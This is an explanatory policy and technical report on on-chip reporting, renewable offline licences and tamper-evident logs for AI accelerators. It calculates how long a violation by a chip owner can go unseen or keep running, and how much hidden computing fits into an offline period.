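# How often AI chips should report, and how long they may run offline

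## What do on-chip reports and renewable chip licences do?

AI accelerators are processors with circuits suited to the arithmetic behind AI models, mainly multiplying large matrices. A common example is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. Companies that train the most capable models run many accelerators together, in some cases more than 100,000, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

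AI chips are attractive to regulators because they are physical objects, and a handful of firms design and manufacture nearly all of them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send anywhere. But once a chip is sold, its maker and the maker's government largely lose track of it. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way to learn who held an AI chip after export.

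Two families of proposals try to close that gap. With on-chip reporting, the chip sends out statements about its use, identity or location at set intervals. A chip licence is a signed message that allows one chip a stated amount of use or time, and the chip stops working unless the licence is renewed. It is different from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. The authority is whoever receives the reports and issues the licences, which could be a national regulator, the manufacturer, or several governments that must sign together. Both ideas are still proposals, and there is no public record of an AI accelerator in service that stops because the authority has not renewed its licence.

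The proposals rely on a few standard pieces of computer security. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce the signature. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity and state, for example which firmware version it runs. A nonce is a number used once. Each request to the chip includes a new nonce, and the signed reply must contain the same number, so an old reply cannot be reused. A usage meter is a counter on the chip that records work done, for instance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.

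### Reporting, licensing and logging

A chip that only reports needs a usage meter and a private key that its owner cannot read. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, the chip signs its meter readings, and the authority checks them against a public key it already holds. Location needs a different check, because a chip could repeat a false address. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia that tests chips sold to Indonesia. If the greatest possible distance is shorter than the distance to China, the chips cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply, but that only enlarges the area where the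 chip could be, and the authority may then assume that the chip is somewhere prohibited.

The chip keeps computing whatever the report contains. If the report shows a breach or never arrives, the authority has to send inspectors, go to court or refuse the next export.

A licensed chip locks when its licences run out, and does no computing until it gets a valid new one. Some versions only throttle the chip, which means reducing its speed or its links to other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that an early scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, would throttle chips to 1% of their full performance. At that rate, 100,000 throttled chips could still deliver about as much raw computing as 1,000 unrestricted ones. However, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many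 threats and disrupts every other job on the same system.

A third design keeps a log on site for later inspection. O'Gara and colleagues mention one variant, the "training transcripts" that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, in which the developer saves snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) during training. Logging could suit a data centre that allows no data out over a network. But the authority learns nothing until an inspector arrives, so the time between visits serves as the reporting interval, and the party that the log may incriminate has to keep it intact until then.

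An authority can combine reports and licences. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) pairs verification, in which users make checkable claims about what they do with a chip, with "operating licenses" for cases such as a user refusing a legally required verification. An authority can go further and make the report a condition of the next licence. An owner who misses a report then loses the use of the chip when the current licence expires.

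### One renewal, step by step

James Petrie has worked out the licence in the most detail, first as a change to firmware and then as circuits spread across the chip. With a nonce, as in Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a renewal goes like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh nonce and sends it to the authority, most likely by way of the chip's owner. A usage report or an attestation can travel with it.
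2. The authority decides whether this owner may go on using this chip. It might refuse because an inspection found the chip missing, or because the owner failed an audit.
3. If the answer is yes, the authority writes a licence that states the nonce and the amount of use it allows, and signs it with its private key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into it, and compares the nonce with the one it sent. If either check fails, the licence has no effect.
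5. The chip adds the stated amount to its allowance, which is the use or time still left on the licences it has accepted. As it works, the usage meter counts the allowance down.
6. At zero the chip locks, and stays locked until it accepts a valid licence. A sensible owner has started again at step 1 well before that.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. The earlier firmware version, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), numbers the licences instead, and the chip rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it used. Its sample licence is a small file good for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days.

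The scheme is usually called offline licensing, meaning that the chip enforces the limit by itself, with no live connection at the moment of enforcement. The chip still needs licences from outside, but these are files and can reach it in many ways. For chips on an isolated network, Petrie suggests that the owner collect the device numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. If the network fails altogether, requests and licences could go by satellite or on a storage device carried by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise has chips "check in" either digitally or through human intermediaries.

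*Resourced Authority* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the scheme that run at different speeds. The authority's decision is slow and needs some form of contact. The metering is fast and happens on the chip, down to each single run of a model. Because decisions are slower than metering, the authority has to grant running time in advance, and the later questions about intervals and grace periods concern how much it grants.

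### Why the chip stops by silence

A chip with a renewable licence stops working unless the authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a dead man's switch, after the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed to prevent the train from braking. If chips instead ran by default until the authority sent a stop command, an owner could block the command by unplugging the network cable. Petrie favours the first arrangement because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, without an internet connection.

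With licences, isolating a chip works against its owner because it also cuts off the renewals, which nobody can forge without the private key. This assumes that the key has not leaked and that the owner cannot tamper with the meter or bypass the lock. Much of the technical literature concentrates on these assumptions. If they hold, the authority can stop a smuggled chip without knowing where it is, simply by refusing to sign further renewals.

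A drawback of renewable licences is that the chip cannot distinguish a refused renewal from a broken connection. An honest owner's chip will therefore also lock if its connection stays down for too long or the authority loses its signing keys.

The stop is also delayed, because a chip can keep running until its current licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies, while CNAS says that it does not imply remote shutdown at will, and that its authors do not want such a power. The two descriptions are compatible, since the authority can decide on a pause at any time, but a chip with ten days left on its licence can run for those ten days. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes licences time-limited because an authority that cannot take a licence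 back can still decline to issue the next one. The shorter the licence, the sooner a pause takes effect, and a licence with no end date could not be revoked in this way.

### Where the idea comes from

The scheme took its present form over ten days in January 2024. On 8 January the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would supply the licence key, which would need periodic renewal. CNAS compares it to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

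On 18 January Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND followed with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, had asked the public for technical solutions that might exempt chips from export restrictions, and the paper was about such exemptions. It called the scheme offline licensing and divided it into three parts that later authors kept: a licence, a meter, and a throttling action for when the licence runs out. Petrie credits both reports with the idea.

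The workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, with Kulp among its lead authors, came out of an August 2024 meeting of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It is more guarded than its predecessors. It lists licensing alongside verifiable reports of training, limits on how many chips may work together, and location checks, and reserves licensing for cases where the risks warrant it or the chip's holder is not trusted. The report points to a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own, but describes research on licensing for AI hardware as nascent.

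In a talk in May 2025, US congressman Bill Foster proposed circuitry that proves a chip's location, together with time-limited licences, as a defence against smuggling (Foster 2025, in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*).

The workshop report lists how much use each licence should allow as an open question, and notes that smaller amounts mean more frequent renewals, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. Petrie's 2025 design is slightly more specific. Petrie suggests that licences stay valid for days, for example, to leave time to repair a broken connection.

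### The quantities on one timeline

Choosing that number requires distinguishing four quantities. The reporting interval (T) is the longest time allowed between two successful reports from a chip. The allowance is what remains on the licences that the chip has accepted. The grace period (G) is the time a chip keeps running after a report is missed or its allowance is spent. Offline endurance is the longest a chip can run without contact, which is the sum of its remaining allowance, any spare licences and the grace period. Petrie's firmware version lets a chip store several spare licences so that a late renewal does not interrupt work.

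In this example, which uses invented figures, a chip must report every 7 days. Each licence covers 10 days of full use, the owner has one spare, and a 3-day grace period begins when the last licence is used up. On day 0, the owner cuts the connection right after the chip reports successfully and receives a fresh licence.

| Day | What happens | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Last contact; the chip holds one new licence and one spare | Allowance of 10 days, plus 10 in reserve |
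| 7 | A report is due and does not arrive | End of the reporting interval |
| 10 | The first licence is spent; the chip loads the spare | Allowance back at 10 days |
| 20 | The spare is spent | Allowance at zero; the grace period begins |
| 23 | The chip locks | End of the offline endurance |

The authority gets its first signal, the earliest moment at which it could notice that something is amiss, on day 7. The chip runs until day 23, because

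offline endurance = allowance + spare licences + grace period = 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 days.

The reporting interval is not part of that sum, so if the authority required daily reports, it would notice the silence on day 1 but the chip would still run until day 23. If the authority only removed the spare licence, the chip would lock on day 13, and the first signal would still come on day 7.

Reports and licences are linked only if the rules link them. An authority could start the grace period at the missed report, however much of its licence the chip has left, and the same chip would then lock on day 10. Each successful report would then act as a renewal, and the time left until the next one is due would become the allowance that matters. How long a licence lasts also depends on its unit. If the meter counts operations, a licence for ten days of full use lasts twenty calendar days on a chip that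 is idle half the time.

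## How long can a violation go unseen, and how long can the chip keep running?

The simplest scheme that links reports to licences grants a chip one licence for each successful report. The licence lasts until the next report is due, T days later, and the owner holds no spares. If the next report does not arrive, the chip keeps running for the grace period G and then locks. Here, T and G are in calendar days, and the chip is assumed to be in constant use. The formulas and worked figures below are original to this report and follow from the definitions given earlier.

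### Starting right after a report

Suppose a company has agreed not to train models above a certain size, and its chips' reports would show a training run that breaks the agreement. The best time for the company to start such a run is just after a successful report, on day 0, because its chips then have a full licence and nobody expects to hear from them for T days. It starts the run and cuts the connection.

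On day T a report is due and does not arrive. This is the first signal, but a weak one, since a damaged cable would cause the same silence. On day T + G the chips lock. The time from the start of a violation to the lock is the stopping latency:

stopping latency = T + G

The lock needs no decision by anyone, but the authority may still not know that the company broke the agreement. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to the authority's finding that one occurred. It includes D, the time the authority needs to analyse the evidence and decide. An authority might excuse silence as a probable network fault until the grace period ends, and only then open an inquiry. In that case

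detection latency = T + G + D

If the company leaves the connection up instead, and the chips report truthfully on day T, the authority has its evidence at once and

detection latency = T + D

The table shows the results for a short and a long interval. The two values of T follow Petrie, whose circuit designs include variants for daily and monthly licences. The values of G and D are invented.

| | Short interval | Long interval |
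|---|---|---|
| Reporting interval T | 1 day | 30 days |
| Grace period G | 3 days | 14 days |
| Time to analyse and decide D | 2 days | 7 days |
| First signal after silence (T) | day 1 | day 30 |
| Lock after silence (T + G) | day 4 | day 44 |
| Finding, if the authority excuses silence until the lock (T + G + D) | day 6 | day 51 |
| Finding, if the chips report truthfully (T + D) | day 3 | day 37 |

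In the short case, the reporting interval accounts for only one of the six days before the finding. Reporting twice a day would bring the finding forward by half a day, so an authority that wants faster findings would do better to shorten the grace period or hire more analysts. In the long case, cutting the interval from 30 days to 15 moves the finding from day 51 to day 36.

Whether these delays are tolerable depends on what the rules are meant to prevent and how much computing the chips can do in the meantime. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, from the literature on arms-control inspections, uses "critical time" to mean the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives. If the critical time were 45 days, detection in the long case would come in time when the chips report truthfully (day 37) but too late when they go silent (day 51).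 The silent chips would have locked on day 44, though, which might be enough for an agreement that only needs the training run to stop.

### A precedent from crashed computers

A quantity closely similar to T + G appears in computer science research on failure detectors, which are programs that monitor other computers for crashes. The monitored computer sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the detector flags a possible crash when a heartbeat is overdue. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) compares two ways of setting the deadline for each heartbeat.

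In the common method, the detector starts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the last heartbeat before a crash was slow, the timer starts late, and detecting the crash can take as long as the maximum message delay plus the full timeout. Chen and colleagues instead set each deadline in advance, at the heartbeat's sending time plus a fixed tolerance. If a computer crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the detector flags it as suspect one interval plus one tolerance later, however slow the network is. The interval and tolerance correspond to T and G.

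The starting point matters more for chips than for heartbeats, because a chip's report may pass through the owner. If the authority counts the next 30 days from when a report arrives, an owner could have the chip sign a clean report five days early, start the violation, and send the report on its due date. The next report would then be due 35 days after the violation began. Counting from the time of signing removes this advantage. The authority can also prevent early signing by withholding the nonce until the due date.

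Another difference is that a deliberate violator can choose when to act, whereas computer crashes are unplanned. An engineer may therefore care about average detection time, but a regulator has to plan for the worst case.

### A violator who keeps reporting

A company that leaves the connection up gives itself away sooner, yet its chips can run for longer. This happens if the authority renews a licence as soon as any report arrives and reads the report afterwards. It then reaches its finding on day T + D. If the company renewed just before that, its chips still have T + G days ahead of them:

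stopping latency = (T + D) + (T + G) = 2T + G + D

The chip locks on day 7 in the short case and day 81 in the long one, compared with days 4 and 44 for a company that goes silent. A rule against early renewal would help a little. In the long case, it would move the last renewal before the finding to day 30 and the lock to day 74.

The authority can avoid the extra delay by reading each report before it renews the licence. If a report shows a violation, the company's chips then lock on day T + G, the same day as if the company had gone silent. But honest owners also have to wait D days for every renewal, which uses up part of their grace period. The wait takes two of the three grace days in the short case, leaving one for a real network fault, and seven of the fourteen in the long case. The authority could restore the full grace period by asking for each report D days before the licence runs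 out. The licence would then have to last D days past the next due date, so in the long case chips that go silent would lock on day 51 instead of day 44.

### When the authority changes its mind

An authority may also want to stop chips whose owners have broken no rule. Petrie mentions that regulators might delay licences more broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. There is then no violation to detect, so the relevant figure is the revocation latency, the time from the authority's decision to withhold licences until the chip locks.

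A chip that renewed just before the decision to revoke has a full licence and a full grace period left, so the revocation latency is at most T + G. This equals the stopping latency for a company that goes silent right after a report, except that revocation latency is counted from the decision. If the authority takes three weeks to decide, the chip can run for those three weeks as well.

A large group of chips stops gradually. If renewals are spread evenly over the interval and all chips were up to date, none locks during the first G days. They then lock at a steady rate until day T + G. In the long case, every chip keeps running for two weeks, half are locked by day 29, and the last locks on day 44. In the short case, they all lock between day 3 and day 4. If the authority announces its decision in advance, owners will hurry to renew, and nearly every chip will then be able to run for the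 full T + G.

### What spare licences add

Petrie leaves the number of spare licences to the regulator, who has to weigh the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. The cost in latency is easy to calculate. If the owner holds n spare licences, each worth T days, a chip that goes silent runs through all of them before its grace period begins:

stopping latency = (n + 1)T + G

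The worst-case revocation latency grows to the same figure. When the first signal comes depends on the reporting rule. If chips must report every T days even with licences in reserve, it still comes on day T. If they make contact only when they need a new licence, the authority has no reason to expect contact before day (n + 1)T. The next table assumes the second rule.

| Spare licences | Short interval: first signal | Short interval: lock | Long interval: first signal | Long interval: lock |
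|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | day 1 | day 4 | day 30 | day 44 |
| 1 | day 2 | day 5 | day 60 | day 74 |
| 3 | day 4 | day 7 | day 120 | day 134 |

In the long case with three spares, an authority that excuses missed reports until the chip locks would reach its finding on day 141, nearly five months after the violation began.

Small licences do not help if the authority hands out many at once. An owner with one daily licence in use and 29 in reserve can keep a chip running for 30 days plus the grace period, the same as with a single monthly licence. The daily scheme is still better in one respect, because with a duty to report every day, the authority would see on day 1 that the chip had stopped reporting.

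An owner can also build up an unintended reserve by renewing well before the old licence runs out. A new licence adds to the allowance instead of replacing it, so the remainder carries forward unless the authority caps the total or requires proof of use first.

### Violations that start at a random moment

Some violations do not begin right after a report. An employee might break a rule without knowing the reporting schedule, or an intruder might take over a company's chips. If the start is equally likely to fall at any point in a fixed interval, the average wait for the next report is half the interval. The averages, without spare licences, are then:

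- first signal: T/2, or 0.5 days in the short case and 15 in the long one
- lock after silence: T/2 + G, or 3.5 and 29 days
- finding, if the authority excuses silence until the lock: T/2 + G + D, or 5.5 and 36 days
- finding, if the chips report truthfully: T/2 + D, or 2.5 and 22 days

These figures hold only for equal gaps between reports. With unequal gaps the average wait is longer, because a random moment is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. Chen and colleagues give the general result, which for report gaps reads:

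average wait = (average gap / 2) × (1 + variance of the gap / average gap²)

If gaps of 5 and 55 days were equally common, the average gap would still be 30 days, but the average wait would rise from 15 days to about 25.

### Would random requests help?

People can evade predictable checks by learning when they happen. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment with inspections of vendors who illegally sold hake, a kind of fish. Vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other combination of frequency and predictability tested. Frequent visits at regular times had given them the best chance to learn the schedule. Fish markets are very different from data centres, but the owner of a chip with a fixed reporting interval would already know the schedule.

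Random inspection dates seem to shorten the time a violation can stay hidden. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, used game theory to analyse a plant that inspectors check with certainty at the end of each year and once in between. The operator wants to hide a violation for as long as possible. If he knows the date of the interim inspection, he can always hide it for at least half a year. If the inspector instead uses the best random schedule, the operator's expected time falls to 1/e (about 37%) of a year, or 134 days. That schedule never puts the interim inspection in the last 37% of the year, because the final check is close enough by then.

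The result depends on the operator not seeing the inspection. In Krieger's model both sides choose their dates at the start of the year, and an earlier paper on the same problem, *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, has this condition in its title. A chip's owner will usually see the request, because it arrives over the owner's network, and random timing then no longer helps. Under Krieger's best random policy, the interim inspection falls on average 0.37 of the way through the year. An operator who waits for it and then starts has an average of 0.63 of a year left, or 231 days, which is worse for the inspector than a fixed date in the middle of the year. No other random choice of date can beat that fixed date either. The operator can start on the first day or wait for the inspection, and the average times from these two options add up to one year, so the better one gives the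 operator at least half a year.

The same holds for a chip that reports repeatedly. If the authority draws each gap independently, an owner who starts a violation right after a report can expect to wait one average gap for the next request, whether the gaps are fixed or random. But with random gaps, the owner can't be sure how long the wait will be. Suppose a forbidden training run takes ten days and leaves no trace afterwards. If the chip reports every 30 days, an owner who starts right after a report will finish unseen. If requests are instead equally likely to come at any time and average one every 30 days, there is a 28% chance that one arrives during the run, whatever day it starts.

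But purely random requests set no upper limit on the gap between reports. With the same daily probability, about 5% of gaps would exceed 90 days. The authority therefore has to set a maximum gap. It could keep the 30-day deadline and add the random requests, so that the next report is due at a random request or 30 days after the last report, whichever comes first. An owner who starts a violation right after a report would then wait 19 days on average for the next one, and at most 30. This schedule would require about 1.6 times as many reports as the deadline alone.

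In the long case, the chip would still lock on day 44. A disconnected chip cannot detect that the authority has sent it a request, so its licence has to last until the latest possible deadline.

Grace periods also weaken random requests. If the authority excuses 14 days of silence, the owner can disconnect the chips from the network, finish the ten-day run, reconnect them and answer late. Random timing deters such a run only if a late answer has consequences or the chip records what it does offline.

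Such a record could make random requests largely unnecessary. *ERASMUS* (2017) proposes it for small unattended devices, which measure their own state at short intervals and store the results until the verifier collects them. An infection can escape notice if it comes and goes between two measurements, and the verifier can't act on a recorded infection until the next collection. A chip that recorded its activity every hour would have 240 entries from a ten-day run, and the authority would see them in the next monthly report even if the owner knew the date. According to *ERASMUS*, taking the measurements at irregular times still has some value, because malware may otherwise leave just before each one.

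*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares the two approaches in a model of a firm and its regulator. In the model, regular reviews work best if the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections work best if it mainly wants to keep the firm behaving well. This favours a fixed reporting interval for chips that keep a reliable record. The case for random requests is stronger if a violation would leave no trace.

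### When the formulas fail

All the detection latencies above assume that the report would reveal the violation. A count of clock cycles shows how much work a chip did, but a forbidden training run and a permitted one can produce the same count. If the report contains only that count, shortening the reporting interval won't solve this problem.

Partial visibility is more likely. Suppose each report has a one-in-five chance of missing an ongoing violation, independently of the others. If an owner starts violating right after a report and keeps reporting, the average detection latency is T / 0.8 + D, or 44.5 days in the long case instead of 37, and there is no longer a firm upper limit. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, added such errors to the game with one hidden inspection a year. With the same one-in-five chance of a miss and no false alarms, the operator's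 expected time under their formula rises from 0.37 to 0.45 of a year.

The meter must also be accurate. If an owner slows a cycle counter to half speed, a 30-day licence lasts 60 days, and the chip locks on day 74 instead of day 44, even if the grace period is timed correctly. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, tamper-resistant metering on AI chips still needs research and has no working prototype. Current chips such as the H100 have performance counters, but these were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

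Finally, a truthful report of a violation has no effect until someone at the authority reads it and refuses the next renewal. The lock after a period of silence, by contrast, only requires that nobody signs a new licence, so even an understaffed authority would achieve it. If several governments share the authority, the refusal may need more than one of them. Petrie gives the example of a rule that two thirds of the approved regulators must sign. With three regulators, two signatures renew a licence, so a government that has found a violation cannot stop the chips alone. The revocation latency of up to T + G starts only when a second government also refuses.

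## How much computing fits into an offline period, and can offline periods be repeated?

Rules on AI training usually count arithmetic operations, so the delays in days need converting:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counted without the shortcut of skipping zeros. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, rounds this up to 10<sup>15</sup>. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 100,000 H100s do the following amount of work in a day:

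100,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Chips that are out of contact with the authority can still exchange data with each other, as they must to train a model together.

Newer chips do more computing per day, so Shavit also considers a hypothetical later chip that does 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about three times the speed of an H100. The table applies the formula to 100,000 chips of each kind, again at 40% utilisation. The rows for 4 and 44 days match the earlier short and long cases, which are how long chips can go without reporting before they lock.

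| | H100 | Chip three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 1 day | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Operations in 4 days | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Operations in 44 days | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.9 days | 23 hours |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 9.6 days |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. 100,000 H100s would therefore have enough time to pass the EU threshold in the short case and the former US threshold in the long case.

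Training a model from a few years ago would fit easily into one offline period. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and training Google's PaLM, from 2022, took 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The same H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in about two hours and PaLM's in 18. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Extending that trend from PaLM gives roughly 6.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a frontier run in 2026, or about 190 days on 100,000 H100s. This crude extrapolation suggests that an owner with that many H100s would need several 44-day offline periods to train a frontier model.

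A single period could be more dangerous than the table suggests. The owner might achieve a higher utilisation, and at full speed the H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days. An authority that wants a safe upper limit should therefore base its calculation on peak speed. The owner might also use the offline period to continue training a model that it has already trained openly to just below a threshold, and a few hours could then be enough to cross it.

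### Hidden work and late disclosure

Suppose the authority lets chips run offline for up to 44 days. Whether this limits the total hidden work depends on what a chip has to prove when it makes contact again.

If the check-in proves only that the chip exists, or where it is, offline periods can be repeated without limit. The owner reconnects the chips, they pass the check, and the next offline period begins. Developers routinely save a model's weights during training, so a run can pause for the check-in and resume afterwards. Over seven periods of 44 days, 100,000 H100s would perform more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the authority's records would show only that the chips were where they should be. More frequent checks, even daily ones, would reduce the distance a chip could travel unnoticed but would not limit its computing, because a location check doesn't measure work even while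 the chip is online.

A cumulative meter counts every operation or clock cycle over the chip's life, keeps its value when the power is off, and cannot be wound back. O'Gara and colleagues call such a component a monotonic counter, and protecting it is a separate hardware problem. At each contact, the chip signs the current total, and the authority subtracts the previous one to find the work done since. The owner can delay disclosing offline work but can't hide its amount permanently unless the chip never makes contact again, in which case it eventually locks. With both a meter and a lock, the unreported work at any moment is therefore at most what the chip can do within one offline endurance, however many offline periods came before.

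Late disclosure is enough to deter some owners. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", who breaks a rule only if he can still appear to comply. Such an owner has little reason to start work that he knows the meter will expose after 44 days. O'Gara and colleagues also consider owners who spend heavily on defeating the mechanism and do not care who finds out. The meter is of little use against them, so the lock has to limit the damage. Late disclosure also cannot undo a training run. Shavit points out that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably, and others can run it on consumer hardware.

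The meter measures the amount of work but not its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting" as a way to narrow down the purpose. The authority estimates total use, for example in active chip-hours, and then checks how much of it the owner's declared work explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

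Ruling out a large run becomes harder as offline periods add up. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 293,000 H100 chip-days. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s supply 3 million chip-days, so their owner would have to explain just over 90% of the month's work to rule out such a run. Over a year, the same chips supply 36.5 million chip-days, and the owner would have to explain 99.2% of the work.

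If an authority required the owner to explain 95% of chip-days each month, and then started again from zero, the owner could pass every check and still have 1.8 million unexplained chip-days by the end of the year, enough for about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The authority therefore has to carry the unexplained remainder forward from one period to the next.

### How linked log entries expose a missing stretch

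A log can show what happened between two meter readings if the owner can't remove parts of it. The standard protection uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

Suppose a chip writes a log entry every hour. Each entry contains a running number, the meter reading, evidence of the chip's activity and the hash of the previous entry. The owner can store the log anywhere, because the chip only has to keep the number and hash of the latest entry.

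In 44 days offline, the chip writes 1,056 entries, numbered 5,001 to 6,056. At the next contact, the authority sends a nonce, and the chip signs it together with its latest entry number, latest hash and meter reading. The owner then hands over the log. If the owner wants to hide ten days of work, each way of doing so leaves a mark:

- Removing the 240 entries leaves a jump in the numbers, and the entry after the gap contains the hash of an entry that is no longer there.
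- Rewriting the entries changes their hashes. The owner would have to change every later entry to match, and the final hash would then differ from the one the chip signed.
- Handing over only the entries before the ten days leaves the log short of number 6,056.
- Stopping the log while the chip works leaves two neighbouring entries whose meter readings are too far apart for one hour's work.

A chip that was switched off for ten days would also have written no entries in that time, but its numbering would continue without a gap and its meter would not have moved. The authority can therefore tell idle time from missing records.

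If a chip's log has a gap, the verifier doesn't know what the chip did during that time. A failed disk can also lose entries, so the rules have to state how much missing work an owner may leave unexplained. Shavit takes a strict view and compares refusing to cooperate with refusing to cooperate in a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

Separate chip logs also don't show the total number of operations used to train a model, because many chips contribute to it and the owner can move it between them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a log that follows the data. A secure device attached to each accelerator counts that accelerator's operations and adds those of other accelerators whose results it used. The device also records the hash and size of data that enters from outside the cluster, because an owner could otherwise "launder" operations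 by removing a half-trained model from the system and reloading it as ordinary data. The log would need about 30 megabytes for a million sources, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

The companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes the records as "receipts" that travel with each intermediate result. An auditor could trace them back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the operations without counting any twice. A model trained over seven offline periods would then have a single total, even if different chips did the work in each period.

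### Shavit's logs and inspections

Shavit's scheme combines logs on the chips with physical inspections. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and hashes the copy. The timing has to be random so that the owner can't swap in false weights just before each copy is made.

The hash can stay in protected memory on the chip, which suits an isolated data centre. Alternatively, the chip can send it to a trusted server and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. A disconnected chip would then stop at its next snapshot. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip could work offline for about ten days on average before stopping.

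Inspectors later select chips at random and visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a transcript of the training run that produced the hashed weights, including the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. To keep the data confidential, the owner at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. An isolated group of chips that both sides trust then repeats selected segments of the run and checks that they produce roughly the recorded weights.

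One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation, so the inspectors only need a sample. For a run that lasts one monitoring period, Shavit's result amounts to:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>s</sup>

Here, s is the number of chips inspected in the period, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and kept a snapshot of it. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would have at least one. The next table gives his estimates of the inspections needed per year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming H100s working at full speed.

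| Operations in the run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – | 60 | 6,020 |

For an owner of 100,000 chips, the middle row comes to little more than two inspections a day. Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more of the chips. Faster chips make runs harder to catch because a run of the same size needs fewer of them. With 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would require roughly 232,000 inspections a year instead of 77,200. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could manage this if each handled 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

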